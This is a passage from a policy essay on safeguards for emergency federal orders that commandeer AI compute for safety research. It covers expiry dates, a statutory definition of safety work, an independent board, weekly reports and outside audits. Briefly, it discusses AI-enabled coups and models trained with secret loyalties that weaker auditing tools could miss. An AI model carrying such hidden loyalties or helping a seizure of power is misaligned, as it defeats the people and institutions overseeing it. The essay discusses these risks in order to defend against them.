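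Congress could adapt these ideas for federal orders by making every compute order expire after 90 days unless both houses voted to extend it. This would solve the veto problem, because a president could no longer prolong an order by vetoing Congress's attempt to end it. After the chips were returned, officials could still keep a copy of the weights or a hacking tool that the agents had written, so the law should also require the program to delete copied models and list everything it keeps.

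The DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688) would mainly guard against political favoritism in spending, by ending the waivers that Trump used for petroleum. Its emergency requirement would be a weaker safeguard because a president can easily meet it. The bill would also move many funding decisions from the president to other executive officials, but most of them still work for the president. It doesn't define AI safety work or specify who should choose the experiments.

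### Who chooses the research

A written definition would make it harder to turn a safety program into something else. It might read like this:

> Safety work means testing, containing, monitoring or correcting an AI model that could cause serious harm. It does not include developing weapons, monitoring people outside the program, or training a model mainly to make it more capable. A project that raises a model's score on the agreed tests of hacking or AI research by more than 5% must stop until the research board approves it.

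The 5% limit is only illustrative, and the tests could miss a dangerous ability, but the definition would still give an employee or a judge a specific standard to check the program against. It should be in a statute, because an agency that wrote its own definition could also rewrite it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests another helpful limit, a ceiling on how much AI systems may speed up research, so that human reviewers can keep pace.

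An independent board could assign the research time, which would make political favoritism harder. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites, as one model. The president appoints and the Senate confirms up to five nuclear safety experts, no more than three of whom can belong to the same party. That board can only make recommendations, so she wants Congress to give an AI board binding authority. She also wants Congress to require a supermajority for decisions that are hard to reverse.

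A Senate-confirmed board to choose the experiments would have to exist before the emergency, since confirmation can take months. The board should also decide which providers supply the chips. Otherwise a president could punish a company by ordering it to supply them, even if the board chose every experiment fairly.

A president could try to fill the board with allies or dismiss members who disagreed. Any safeguard that depends on appointments has this weakness. In June 2025, Trump fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has binding powers over nuclear reactors. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* describes leaders who cynically claim to be preventing a coup while installing their own people to supervise the laboratories, though the commenter offers this only as something to consider.

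### Reports and outside audits

The defense secretary sends Congress the Pentagon inspector general's findings twice a year and publishes them within 60 days, so a program under a 90-day order could end before anyone in Congress read about it. A weekly report would be more useful. It could list the chip-hours used by each project, the companies that lost capacity and the official who approved each change, with secret details in a classified annex.

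Reports would help Congress notice favoritism and changes of purpose, but they would make a difference only if members acted on them. They also wouldn't help with an accident that a company had never disclosed. Whistleblower protections for AI employees and mandatory incident reports to Congress could help with that, and 80,000 Hours sees some sign that they could win the 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes needed to override a veto. It also suggests asking companies under oath which models they are training and how much compute they are using. Officials would need the same information to decide which chips to use under an emergency order.

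Outside auditors could check whether the reports were true and whether anyone had tampered with a model. To look for secret loyalties, they would need to examine the training data and code as well as the finished model. Davidson and colleagues warn that auditors could still miss a well-hidden loyalty if their own AI tools were much weaker than the developer's. Using several auditors with models from different companies would make this less likely. Audits also take time, so they may deter abuse more than they prevent it.

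Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with AI expertise. But a president can dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed about 17 in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office would be better protected because it works for Congress, though it would have to hire or borrow people who understand frontier models.

Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power. The most durable safeguards are those a president can't cancel alone, such as an expiry date in a statute, money that Congress must renew, and a developer's control of its own weights. A developer that ran the model on its own machines could cut off a program that began building weapons, but it could also cut off a legitimate program it disliked. The contract should therefore let the developer suspend access only for a listed violation and require a court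 to rule within days.
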